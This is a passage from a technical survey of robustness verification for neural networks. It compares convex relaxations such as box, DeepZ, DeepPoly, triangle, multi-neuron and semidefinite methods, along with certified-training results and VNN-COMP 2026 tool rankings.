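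A linear program avoids the list by treating every neuron as a variable, with three inequalities for each unstable one, so its size grows in proportion to the network's. But the verifier has to solve two programs per neuron, one for each end of its range, which is slow. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports that on a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, DeepPoly took 5.6 seconds per image and the linear programs took 47 minutes.

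Multi-neuron relaxations take even more computation. A group of k unstable neurons can have 2^k combinations of active and inactive states, and the relaxation has to enclose all of them in a 2k-dimensional space, with one input and one output coordinate per neuron.

### The convex relaxation barrier

If the triangle relaxation dominates all the fast methods, solving its linear programs might remove most of those methods' imprecision. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*.

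The framework of Salman and colleagues covers every method that bounds each activation function by a convex function from below and a concave function from above. For ReLUs, the tightest such pair gives the triangle relaxation, and Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly are all looser versions of it. The framework also covers methods based on duality, which replace the equations that define each layer with penalties for violating them. Some of these methods start from the original, non-convex problem, but Salman and colleagues proved that even with the best penalties they give exactly the bound of the best convex relaxation. This is because the penalties are linear, and a linear function has the same minimum over an activation function's graph as over the graph's convex hull.

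The experiment used a cluster of 1,000 machines to solve the triangle's linear program for every neuron and then for the output, which took more than 22 years of processor time. The table shows results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained on MNIST. Robust error is the share of test images for which the network misclassifies some input within distance ε. An exact solver with a one-hour time limit gave lower and upper bounds on it. The fast method is an algorithm by Wong and Kolter that uses one lower line per neuron.

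| Training | ε | True robust error | Triangle's upper bound | Fast method's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.03 | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

In the third row, the triangle's error bound is about 10 percentage points tighter than the fast method's, but it still overstates the error by at least 27 points. In the last row, training on a relaxation's own bound produced a network on which both methods come close to the true error, so the size of the gap depends on the network as well as on the relaxation.

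A second experiment compared the largest radius that each method could certify with the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded. On MNIST, for networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, the attack's radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. The experiment used only ten images per dataset, and some of the gap may be due to the attack, since a better one might have succeeded at a smaller radius. The first experiment avoids this problem because the exact solver proved its upper limits.

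### Getting past the triangle

The way past the triangle is to leave the plane of one neuron's input and output, and there are two directions to go.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues still treat one neuron at a time, but look at all the numbers that feed into it instead of only their weighted sum. In the worked network, the chord for a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is exact at only two of the four corners of the input square. The inequalities

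a ≤ 1 + x₁ and a ≤ 1 + x₂

are together exact at all four. For b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the corresponding inequalities are b ≤ 1 + x₁ and b ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding a ≤ 1 + x₂ to b ≤ 1 − x₂ gives r ≤ 2, the exact maximum, where the triangle gives 3.

The general rule for y = ReLU(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b) over a box needs some notation. For each input, let pᵢ be the end of its range that makes wᵢxᵢ smallest and qᵢ the other end. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the value of the weighted sum, including b, when the inputs in I are at pᵢ and the rest at qᵢ. Whenever ℓ(I) is at least 0 but adding one more input h to I would make it negative, the inequality

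y ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ) + ℓ(I)(x_h − p_h)/(q_h − p_h)

holds, with the sum taken over I. With the two lower bounds y ≥ 0 and y ≥ Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, these inequalities describe the convex hull exactly. The improvement over the triangle can grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

A neuron with 100 inputs can have about 5 × 10³⁰ of these inequalities, too many for any verifier to list, but finding the one that a given point violates most takes only linear time. FastC2V, the quick version of the method, runs DeepPoly, finds the point that attains DeepPoly's bound, and replaces upper lines with inequalities that this point violates. OptC2V adds violated inequalities to the triangle's linear program in three rounds.

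The other approach is to enclose several neurons together. The inputs of a and b in the worked network are s = x₁ + x₂ and t = x₁ − x₂. Each ranges over [−2, 2], but jointly they fill only the diamond |s| + |t| ≤ 2. On the diamond, ReLU(s) + ReLU(t) never exceeds 2, so a joint relaxation can include the inequality a + b ≤ 2. If s and t could take every value in the square, the joint relaxation would be no tighter than the two separate triangles, because the convex hull of the two ReLUs would be the product of those triangles. Multi-neuron relaxations therefore help only when the verifier has constraints on how the neurons' inputs vary together.

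Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested their methods on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, excluding those the network misclassifies, and compared them with published results for the multi-neuron verifier kPoly. Each entry shows the number of images certified and the average time per image. The last column counts the images for which an attack found no counterexample, so no sound verifier could certify more.

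| Network | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle | OptC2V | kPoly | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 100 | 160 (0.7 s) | 279 (8.7 s) | 201 (51 s) | 429 (137 s) | 441 | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 × 200 | 259 (5.6 s) | 392 (57 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 506 | 911 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 652 (7.4 s) | 691 (16 s) | 743 (25 s) | 771 (102 s) | 736 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 359 (2.8 s) | 390 (15 s) | 373 (38 s) | 398 (105 s) | 399 | 482 |

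FastC2V keeps only one upper and one lower line per neuron, yet it certified more images than the triangle on six of the seven networks in the full test, in much less time. One well-chosen inequality from outside the plane usually helped more than the triangle's second lower line. On the fully connected networks, though, even the best method certified hundreds fewer images than the limit.

Relaxing all neurons jointly takes a lot of computation, so Shmuel and Katz (2026) relax only a few jointly in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*. They choose these neurons with the rules that complete verifiers already use to decide which neuron's sign to fix first. These rules select neurons with loose bounds. The other neurons keep their ordinary linear bounds. By construction, the result is never looser than the single-neuron bounds it starts from. Adding this method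 to the verifier Marabou let it solve 49% more queries on fully connected MNIST networks, with 17% less running time.

### Semidefinite relaxations

A ReLU also satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(y − x) = 0, which together define it, and only the last condition is nonlinear. A semidefinite relaxation replaces each product of two variables with a new variable and requires the matrix of these new variables to have no negative eigenvalues, as a matrix of the actual products would. It therefore includes relations between all the neurons of a layer. The matrix has about n² entries for n neurons and the solving time grows roughly as n³, which makes the method impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons.

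*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives a linear bound from the semidefinite problem for perturbations of limited Euclidean length, adding only one parameter per layer. Take the sum of 100 ReLUs whose inputs form a vector of length at most 1. A method that treats each neuron separately uses the range [−1, 1] and the chord x/2 + 1/2, so it bounds the sum of the outputs by half the sum of the inputs plus 50. But ReLU(x) − x/2 is |x|/2, and the absolute values of the 100 inputs add up to at most 10, so the constant can be 5 instead of 50. The SDP-CROWN formula gives this smaller constant. Since half the sum of the inputs is at most 5, the final bound is 55 with separate chords and 10 with SDP-CROWN, and 10 is the true maximum. For n neurons, the gain can reach a factor of √n.

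On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons, SDP-CROWN verified 63.5% of the images, compared with 2.5% for α-CROWN, 5.0% for β-CROWN and 6.0% for BICCOS, another bound-propagation verifier. A crude method that only multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector verified 47.5%, so a good part of SDP-CROWN's lead comes from not enclosing the input ball in a box.

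The quality of SDP-CROWN's bounds also depends on the network. SDP-CROWN describes the inputs of each layer by an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. An affine layer generally tilts this ellipsoid, so SDP-CROWN has to enclose the result in a larger, untilted ellipsoid, much as box analysis does with a rotated square. This loosens the bounds only a little if training has limited how much the layers stretch their inputs, but on other networks the bounds can become useless. The affine-image method that Chiu and colleagues published in 2026 keeps the tilted set and replaces the computationally demanding matrix condition with a simpler one that implies it. When they combined the method with splitting into cases, its advantage in verified accuracy over the best earlier methods grew to between 27% and 63.5%.

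Semidefinite bounds can be exact in special cases. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2026) gives conditions for exactness that one can check in advance. The network must have one hidden layer, and each unstable ReLU may share inputs with at most one other. Neurons in a fully connected layer normally share all their inputs, so ordinary networks with more than two unstable neurons fail the condition.

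### A barrier for every convex relaxation

Multi-neuron relaxations can be tighter than the triangle relaxation, but their error can still be arbitrarily large. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) show this even for the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation, which takes the exact convex hull of all the neurons in a layer at once.

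Their example has two inputs in [−1, 1] and computes

- u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),
- the output |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, with the help of four more ReLUs.

The network can reach (u₁, u₂) = (2, 0) and (0, 2), but not (1, 1), because when u₁ and u₂ are both positive, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. Since (1, 1) is the midpoint of (2, 0) and (0, 2), every convex set that contains the reachable points also contains (1, 1), and no constraint on a later layer can remove it. The output there is 0, so the relaxation's lower bound is at most 0, while the true minimum is 1. Multiplying the output weights by a large number makes this error arbitrarily large.

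A relaxation that takes the convex hull over several consecutive layers would handle this network. Mao and colleagues prevent this by inserting identity layers, which pass their inputs on unchanged, between the part that computes u₁ and u₂ and the part that computes the output. With enough identity layers, a relaxation that covers any fixed fraction of the layers below 100% cannot cover both parts together. They therefore propose the name "universal convex barrier" for what researchers had regarded as a limit of single-neuron methods. The proofs are formalised in Lean.

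A verifier has to split the problem into cases to get exact bounds on every network. A tighter relaxation still helps, because it can finish a case while some neurons in it are still unstable. Mao and colleagues prove that their layerwise relaxation never needs more cases than a single-neuron one, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer than DeepPoly.

### Which functions an analysis can handle exactly

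So far the network has been fixed, but many networks can compute the same function, and an analysis may be exact on one and loose on another. Baader and colleagues therefore ask which functions have at least one network on which a given analysis finds the exact output range for every input box. They consider continuous piecewise-linear functions, the only functions ReLU networks can compute.

| Functions of one variable | Box | DeepPoly-0 and DeepPoly-1 | Triangle | Multi-neuron |
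|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Convex | no | yes | yes | yes |
| All | no | left open | left open | yes |

For monotone functions, the building block is a step that rises from 0 at x₀ to β at x₁:

β − ReLU(β − β·ReLU(x − x₀)/(x₁ − x₀)).

The inner ReLU clips values below 0 and the outer one clips values above β, and the box rule computes the exact output interval of each. Any increasing function is a constant plus a sum of such steps. Every step has its minimum at the left end of an interval and its maximum at the right end, so adding their ranges loses no precision.

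Box analysis does not give the exact range of the convex function |x|. If |x| is written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), box analysis gives [0, 2] on the interval [−1, 1] instead of [0, 1], because it adds the maxima of the two terms even though they occur at opposite ends of the interval. A theorem by Mirman and co-authors, which Baader and colleagues cite, shows that box analysis is also inexact for every other network that computes |x|.

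DeepPoly-0 gets the range [0, 1] from the same network, because the two upper chords, (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, add up to 1 and both lower lines are 0. The same approach works for other convex functions if the network starts from the minimum and adds a ReLU for each kink, opening away from the minimum. The direction matters, since DeepPoly-0 was not exact on the earlier form of |x|, 2·ReLU(x) − x. The triangle is exact whichever way the ReLUs open, so the number of networks it is exact on doubles with every kink.

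### The winner depends on how the function is written

ReLU(x) and x + ReLU(−x) are the same function. In the second form, DeepPoly-1 uses ReLU(−x) ≥ −x, so the lower bound on the whole expression is x − x = 0, which is the lower line of DeepPoly-0 for ReLU(x). DeepPoly-0 uses ReLU(−x) ≥ 0 in the same form, so the lower bound is x, which is the lower line of DeepPoly-1 for ReLU(x). The upper line is the original chord in both cases. The rewriting therefore swaps the two relaxations exactly, and Baader and colleagues conclude that both relaxations can handle the same class of functions.

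So whenever DeepPoly-0 gives tighter bounds than DeepPoly-1 on some network, rewriting every ReLU(x) as x + ReLU(−x) gives a network that computes the same function and on which DeepPoly-1 is tighter by the same margin. Any comparison between these two relaxations therefore holds only for particular weights. DeepZ and the triangle relaxation give the same sets before and after the rewriting. DeepPoly with its area rule does too, except when the areas tie, because the rewriting doesn't change the areas. Box analysis gives looser bounds after the rewriting. For x in [−1, 1], it gives [−1, 2] for x + ReLU(−x) but [0, 1] for ReLU(x).

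### The maximum of two numbers

With two variables, a very simple function defeats every relaxation that works in the plane of one ReLU's input and output. The natural network for the maximum is

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

For inputs in [0, 1]², the chord gives the upper bound y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2. At x = y = 1 this is 3/2, while the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no other ReLU network avoids the problem:

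1. Any ReLU network divides its inputs into finitely many pieces on which it is linear. One can therefore find a small square around some point with x = y on which each ReLU either never switches or switches exactly where x = y.
2. On that square, a network with a single ReLU of x − y can replace the whole network, and the triangle's bounds for it are at least as tight.
3. To compute the maximum, this network has to be y + ReLU(x − y), whose upper bound is too high.

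Exact analysis of max(x, y) on a box only requires evaluating the function at two corners, because it increases in both variables. The failure comes from restricting the relaxation to the plane of the neuron's input and output. If z = ReLU(x − y), the tighter inequalities for several inputs are z ≤ x and z ≤ 1 − y, and the second gives y + z ≤ 1. Mao and colleagues work through the same case and extend it to the maximum of any number of variables by nesting. A verifier that groups only unstable neurons, as the early multi-neuron method k-ReLU does, still gets an upper bound of 3/2, because there is only one unstable neuron.

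They also prove that every piecewise-linear function on a given input region can be represented by a network that the tightest layerwise relaxation bounds exactly. The proof takes any network for the function and adds layers that clip its output to the true range. This doesn't help in practice, because adding those layers requires already knowing the range.

### Box analysis can come arbitrarily close

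All these impossibility results are about exact bounds. Even box analysis is enough if a small error is acceptable. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any ε > 0, there is a ReLU network whose box bounds are within ε of the function's true range on every input box. Baader and colleagues attribute this theorem to work from 2020, and *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends it to a wide class of other activation functions. The theorem also holds for every relaxation that dominates the box.

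This does not contradict the theorem about max(x, y), because the impossibility proof needs only one square, however small, on which the bound is not exact. On a square of side s along the diagonal, the triangle's upper bound for y + ReLU(x − y) is too high by s/2, so the error is small but not zero on small squares.

The approximation theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that it is small or that training will find it. For a fixed architecture, Jovanović and colleagues prove that the best certified robustness over all possible weights is at least as high with a dominating relaxation as with the one it dominates. In practice, however, training with box bounds often gives better results than training with HBox.

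## Which relaxation certifies more on trained networks

We need experiments to tell which of two incomparable relaxations certifies more on trained networks, because the proofs and small examples so far don't show this. The experiments run both relaxations on the same inputs and count how many each certifies. These counts depend strongly on the training method.

### DeepZ against DeepPoly

Later experiments mostly follow the design of the early ones. In the paper that introduced DeepPoly, Singh and colleagues took the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10 and left out those that the network misclassified. For several radii ε, they measured the share of the remaining images that each verifier certified. They did not include box analysis. They had already found that DeepZ and Fast-Lin are equally precise, so most of the tests compared only DeepPoly and DeepZ.

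On networks without any defence against attacks, DeepPoly certified many more images than DeepZ. On a fully connected MNIST network with nine layers and 1,810 hidden neurons, DeepPoly certified 69% of the images at ε = 0.01 and DeepZ certified 46%, and DeepPoly was up to four times as fast. On a network with 4,106 hidden neurons, DeepPoly certified 79% and DeepZ 58%. On three fully connected CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 0.001, DeepPoly's share was 20 to 23 percentage points higher.

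Singh and colleagues also counted unstable neurons in two of the MNIST networks, and DeepPoly always left fewer than DeepZ. This helps explain the size of the gap, because narrower ranges in one layer leave fewer neurons to approximate in the next, and a small advantage can grow with depth.

The picture changes on convolutional networks trained with DiffAI, a method that trains a network to be easy to certify.

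| Network (hidden neurons) | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly | DeepZ time | DeepPoly time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (34,688) | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s | 50 s |
| MNIST (34,688) | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s | 61 s |
| MNIST (34,688) | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |
| MNIST (88,500) | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s | 400 s |
| CIFAR-10 (62,464) | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 s | 322 s |
| CIFAR-10 (62,464) | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s | 331 s |

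The paper describes DeepPoly as "always more precise" than its competitors on these benchmarks, but the second row contradicts this, as does the paper's remark that DeepZ certified slightly more on a smaller DiffAI network for ε up to 0.10. At ε = 0.12 on that network, DeepPoly certified 70% and DeepZ 53%.

With at most 100 images, a difference of one percentage point is about one image, so the second row is no evidence that DeepZ is generally better at that radius. But both verifiers ran on the same images, so if DeepZ certified more of them, it certified at least one that DeepPoly did not. This shows that the two relaxations can be incomparable on an ordinary benchmark, as well as on networks built to show it. The other rows give only totals, so they may include more such images.

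DeepZ was three to ten times as fast as DeepPoly on these convolutional networks, although it was slower on fully connected ones. Each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a few others, and Singh and colleagues explain that zonotopes exploit this better than DeepPoly's expressions.

### Why training changes the ranking

During training, DiffAI computes bounds with a zonotope-based analysis and adjusts the weights to improve those bounds. This plausibly favours DeepZ, which also uses zonotopes. Singh and colleagues don't test this idea, and it doesn't explain DeepPoly's lead at larger radii.

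Box analysis misses the cancellation between paths whose weight products have opposite signs. For example, a linear network with products of 3 and −2 computes 3x − 2x = x, but its box is five times as wide as the exact range. A second network with products of 1 and 0 computes the same function, and its box is exact. Ordinary training doesn't favour the second network, because both networks have the same outputs, but training that penalises wide box bounds does.

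After enough training on box bounds, little cancellation remains for box analysis to miss. This fits the large rise in box tightness that Mao and colleagues measured after such training. The remaining difference between box and DeepZ comes from the ReLU step, where box gives the exact output range and DeepZ allows negative outputs. Box can therefore go from being the loosest analysis to the tightest on networks trained this way.

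Jovanović and colleagues trained fully connected MNIST networks with different relaxations and computed bounds on each network with all of them. The relaxation used in training typically gave the tightest bounds. Their plots show only a single input, but in their main experiments they certified each network with the relaxation used to train it because this was usually the best choice.

The training method can matter far more than the choice of relaxation. Jovanović and colleagues trained a small convolutional MNIST network on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause a mistake. At ε = 0.3, the network withstood their attack on 91.0% of test images, but the best of five relaxations certified only 11.9%. When they instead trained the same architecture using the bounds from a relaxation, the worst of the five certified 69.8%.

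### The paradox of certified training

Certified training minimizes the usual training loss, but computes it from worst-case scores given by a relaxation. For each training image, these scores are a lower bound for the correct class and upper bounds for the other classes.

A tighter relaxation should work better, since its worst case is closer to the real one. To test this, Jovanović and colleagues first measured how tight each relaxation is. They took an ordinarily trained network, plotted the percentage of images that each relaxation certified against the radius, and computed the area under the curve. Box analysis scored 0.73, the same as a method that certifies every image up to a radius of 0.0073 and none beyond it. CROWN scored 3.36.

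They then trained new networks with each relaxation. The table shows the scores and the percentage of test images certified after training, at ε = 0.3 for the first three networks and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. CROWN-IBP here uses box ranges for the intermediate neurons and CROWN only for the final bounds.

| Relaxation | Tightness score | MNIST, convolutional | MNIST, fully connected | FashionMNIST, fully connected | CIFAR-10, convolutional |
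|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.73 | 86.8 | 74.0 | 40.4 | 29.0 |
| HBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | 57.0 | 39.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4 | 70.5 | 41.1 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 | 64.2 | 35.0 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | 57.3 | 30.2 | out of memory |

The order is almost exactly reversed in the column for the convolutional MNIST network, which has the same architecture as the network used for the scores. This reversal is the paradox of certified training. The pattern is less clear in the other columns, and CROWN-IBP slightly beats the box in one of them, but no tighter relaxation beats the box consistently.

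Jovanović and colleagues repeated the tightness measurement on seven more networks and call the ordering consistent. CROWN was always first, DeepZ second and the box last, but HBox and CROWN-IBP swapped places on three of the eight networks. None of the eight had gone through certified training, which can change the ordering, as described above.

HBox is the clearest case because it dominates the box. Certifying the box-trained network with HBox would give at least 86.8%, so good weights for HBox exist, but training with HBox did not reach them. The cause must therefore be the search for weights, not what HBox can certify.

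### Continuity and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues propose two reasons why the search goes wrong. One is that some bounds jump when a weight changes slightly.

Their example has one input x in [−1, 1], one trainable number w, and the output ReLU(x + w) + 1. The ReLU's input range is [w − 1, w + 1], so the neuron is unstable for w between −1 and 1. In that range, the output's true minimum is 1, and box analysis finds it. CROWN, which chooses its lower line by the area rule, uses slope 0 up to w = 0 and also gets 1. Just above w = 0 it switches to slope 1, and the lower bound drops to w, which is almost 0.

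Suppose an optimiser minimises this bound starting from w = 0.1, where the bound is 0.1. The gradient there is 1, so the optimiser decreases w. A step of 0.2 takes it to w = −0.1, where the bound has risen to 1 and the gradient is 0, so the gradient no longer indicates which way to move w to reduce the bound.

HBox's bounds jump for a different reason. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x + w), so their difference is always 0. While the neurons are unstable, HBox bounds them separately and gives the difference a lower bound of −(1 + w), which approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 the neurons become stable, HBox handles them exactly, and the bound jumps to 0. DeepZ's bound is −(1 − w²)/2, which reaches 0 without a jump. Jovanović and colleagues prove that box and DeepZ bounds are continuous in the weights of every network.

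DeepZ has the other problem, which they call sensitivity. Shift the first layer's weights by an amount δ along the gradient and follow the bounds as functions of δ. As long as no neuron changes between stable and unstable, box and HBox bounds are built from linear functions and stay simple. DeepZ multiplies by the slope u/(u − l), a ratio of two functions of δ. Adding up M such ratios with different denominators can multiply the degree by M, and each later ReLU layer can triple it. With M neurons per layer and B hidden layers after the first, the degree can reach

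2 · 3^B · M^(B+1).

For four hidden layers of 100 neurons, the upper limit on the degree is 5.4 billion. CROWN has the same limit, and CROWN-IBP has a somewhat smaller one. Functions of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. The actual degree may be lower, though, and the limit doesn't measure how bumpy the loss is.

### How much the two properties explain

Box analysis is the only one of the five relaxations that is neither discontinuous nor sensitive, which fits its good results. HBox is discontinuous, DeepZ is sensitive, and CROWN and CROWN-IBP have both problems.

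But the number of problems a relaxation has doesn't predict the order among the other four. CROWN-IBP has both problems, yet it beats DeepZ in every column of the table and HBox in three of the four. Tightness presumably still helps, and Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that the balance between the three properties varies between settings.

They also tried to repair the relaxations, but none of the modified versions did better than the box. If CROWN always uses slope 1, as DeepPoly-1 does, the area rule no longer causes jumps. But a new jump appears where u passes 0, because the lower bound of a nearly inactive neuron jumps from near l to 0. Training with this version worked less well than training with CROWN.

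Another experiment changed box analysis. One version widened every neuron's range by a fixed amount at both ends. Other versions widened it by less, but by an amount that jumped as the weights changed, which made them tighter but discontinuous. With a fixed amount of 1, the continuous version certified 80.0% of MNIST images on average over four runs. The version with the fewest jumps certified 81.8%, and the one with the most certified 57.0%. A few jumps are therefore acceptable in exchange for tighter bounds, but classifying a relaxation only as continuous or discontinuous leaves out how many jumps it has.

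Another concern is that Jovanović and colleagues tuned every method thoroughly on MNIST but reused those settings for FashionMNIST. For CIFAR-10, they started from settings used in earlier work. They repeated part of the study with other initialisations, optimisers and learning rates and reached the same conclusions. However, the networks were small, and CROWN needed too much memory for the CIFAR-10 network.

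The best test of this explanation is to smooth the loss without changing the relaxation. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* does this by averaging the loss over small random changes to all the weights. Averaging turns jumps in the loss into slopes that gradient descent can follow, and it removes shallow local minima. On one small convolutional network, random changes with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ were too small to remove a bad local minimum from DeepPoly's loss. A standard deviation of 5 · 10⁻⁵ removed it, but 5 · 10⁻⁴ flattened the loss so much that the useful minimum vanished too.

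The table shows certified accuracy, the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which its robustness is proven. PGPE estimates the smoothed loss without gradients, while RGS uses gradients and is up to 40 times as fast.

| Relaxation in training | Ordinary gradient | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 91.23 | 87.02 | 90.46 |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76 | 90.23 | 90.71 |
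| DeepPoly | 90.04 | 91.53 | 91.88 |

With either kind of smoothing, the tighter relaxation gives the better network. This is stronger evidence than the correlations because only the search method changed. The practical gain is small, however, since the best smoothed result is 0.65 percentage points above ordinary box training. Smoothing made box training worse.

### The best training results still use the box

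Smoothing has not replaced the box relaxation in certified training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still describes the box as the method of choice for computing bounds, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places it at the core of all recent leading methods. Researchers continue to work on training with tighter relaxations, partly because of theoretical results, such as those of Baader and colleagues, on which functions each relaxation can handle.

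The leading methods no longer use the plain box loss, though. Penalising wide box bounds rules out many accurate networks along with the fragile ones, so pure box training costs a lot of ordinary accuracy. Two methods weaken the penalty:

- SABR runs an attack to find a damaging input, then computes box bounds only on a small box around it. These bounds do not cover the whole region, so they prove nothing, but they are less pessimistic.
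- MTL-IBP adds α times the box loss to 1 − α times the loss on an adversarial example, with α between 0 and 1.

Neither loss has to guarantee robustness, because a separate verifier certifies the network after training. An older approach, which starts training with CROWN-IBP bounds and gradually moves to box bounds, also often beats training with box bounds alone.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that researchers have compared certified training methods badly. Each method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, but most papers report only one point on the trade-off curve, usually after tuning by hand. Kaulen and colleagues used an automated search to trace the whole curve for each method. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the search found settings for SABR and MTL-IBP that beat the previously published results.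 SABR was generally better at high ordinary accuracy, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees. Recent progress looked smaller than the original papers suggested, especially at larger radii. Older comparisons between relaxations in training may have the same problem, since a method that received less tuning looks worse than it is.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists current accuracy figures for six networks that Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP. α,β-CROWN tried to verify 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

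| Dataset and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

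In the first two rows, enough images timed out to affect the comparison. If all of them were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%, reversing their order. So even after training with the loosest relaxation, the measured robustness depends on how good the final verifier is.

### What the leading verifiers use

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, compares whole tools on hardware of equal cost. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the 2026 results list thirteen tools. A tool gets 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. On each of the 24 benchmarks in the main track, the organisers scale the points so that the best tool gets 100. The table shows some of the 2026 results. It includes star sets, which are like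 zonotopes with extra linear constraints on the noise symbols.

| Place | Tool | Score | Properties proved | Main enclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | Linear bounds with optimised slopes |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | Linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | Zonotopes |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | Star sets |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | Zonotopes |
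| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | Linear bounds with optimised slopes |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | Box |

α,β-CROWN came first again. Vibecheck, a new tool that its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, was close behind. The organisers conclude that, as in 2025, the best tools propagate linear bounds on graphics processors and split the problem into cases.

The tools in the table differ in how they split problems as well as in their relaxations, so the table does not rank the relaxations themselves. SuperSimple uses the same kind of linear bounds as the winner but never splits a problem, and it proved about a quarter as many properties. Agate, which combines plain box analysis with splitting of the input region, lost its points because a bug made its counterexamples invalid, but its proofs are still informative. On ACAS Xu, a benchmark of aircraft collision-avoidance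 networks with only five inputs, Agate proved 85 properties and SuperSimple 54, out of 139 that the best tools proved. With few inputs, splitting can make up for a much looser relaxation. Outside ACAS Xu and one benchmark with 30 inputs, Agate proved almost no properties.

Tools with similar relaxations can also differ more in how many properties they prove than tools with different ones. On CIFAR-100 networks, PyRAT proved 88 properties with zonotopes, while Bright proved 89 and α,β-CROWN proved 127, both with linear bounds and splitting. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, PyRAT proved 387 and Bright proved 278.

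The choice of problems also affects the counts. The α,β-CROWN team built the CIFAR-100 benchmark and made it harder by removing the images that plain CROWN could certify. SuperSimple proved nothing on it, but because of this filter, that result is weak evidence of how often linear bounds are enough in general. On a malware-detection benchmark without this filter, SuperSimple proved 120 properties, one fewer than the winner.

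Another benchmark has 60 properties of the six MTL-IBP networks. α,β-CROWN proved 27 of them, Vibecheck 22, PyRAT 6 and SuperSimple none. The properties are harder to prove than those of typical test images, because Kaulen chose them by how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them, and it had taken more than 100 seconds or timed out on six in ten. Linear bounds alone were not enough for such images, even though the networks had been trained with box bounds.

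## Combining relaxations in one verifier

If two sound analyses each compute a set that contains every value the network can produce, the intersection of the two sets also contains all of these values. The intersection is therefore sound, and it is at least as tight as either set. This means a verifier can run two incomparable relaxations and intersect their results instead of choosing between them.

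The network analyzed by hand earlier shows the gain. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], r is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the output m is ReLU(r) + 0.5. Box analysis gives r the range [0, 4] and DeepZ gives it [−1, 3], so r lies in [0, 3]. The second ReLU is then stable, and the verifier copies the affine form of r instead of adding another parallelogram. The range for m is [0.5, 3.5], which proves that m is always positive and stays below 4, whereas each analysis alone proves only one of these properties.

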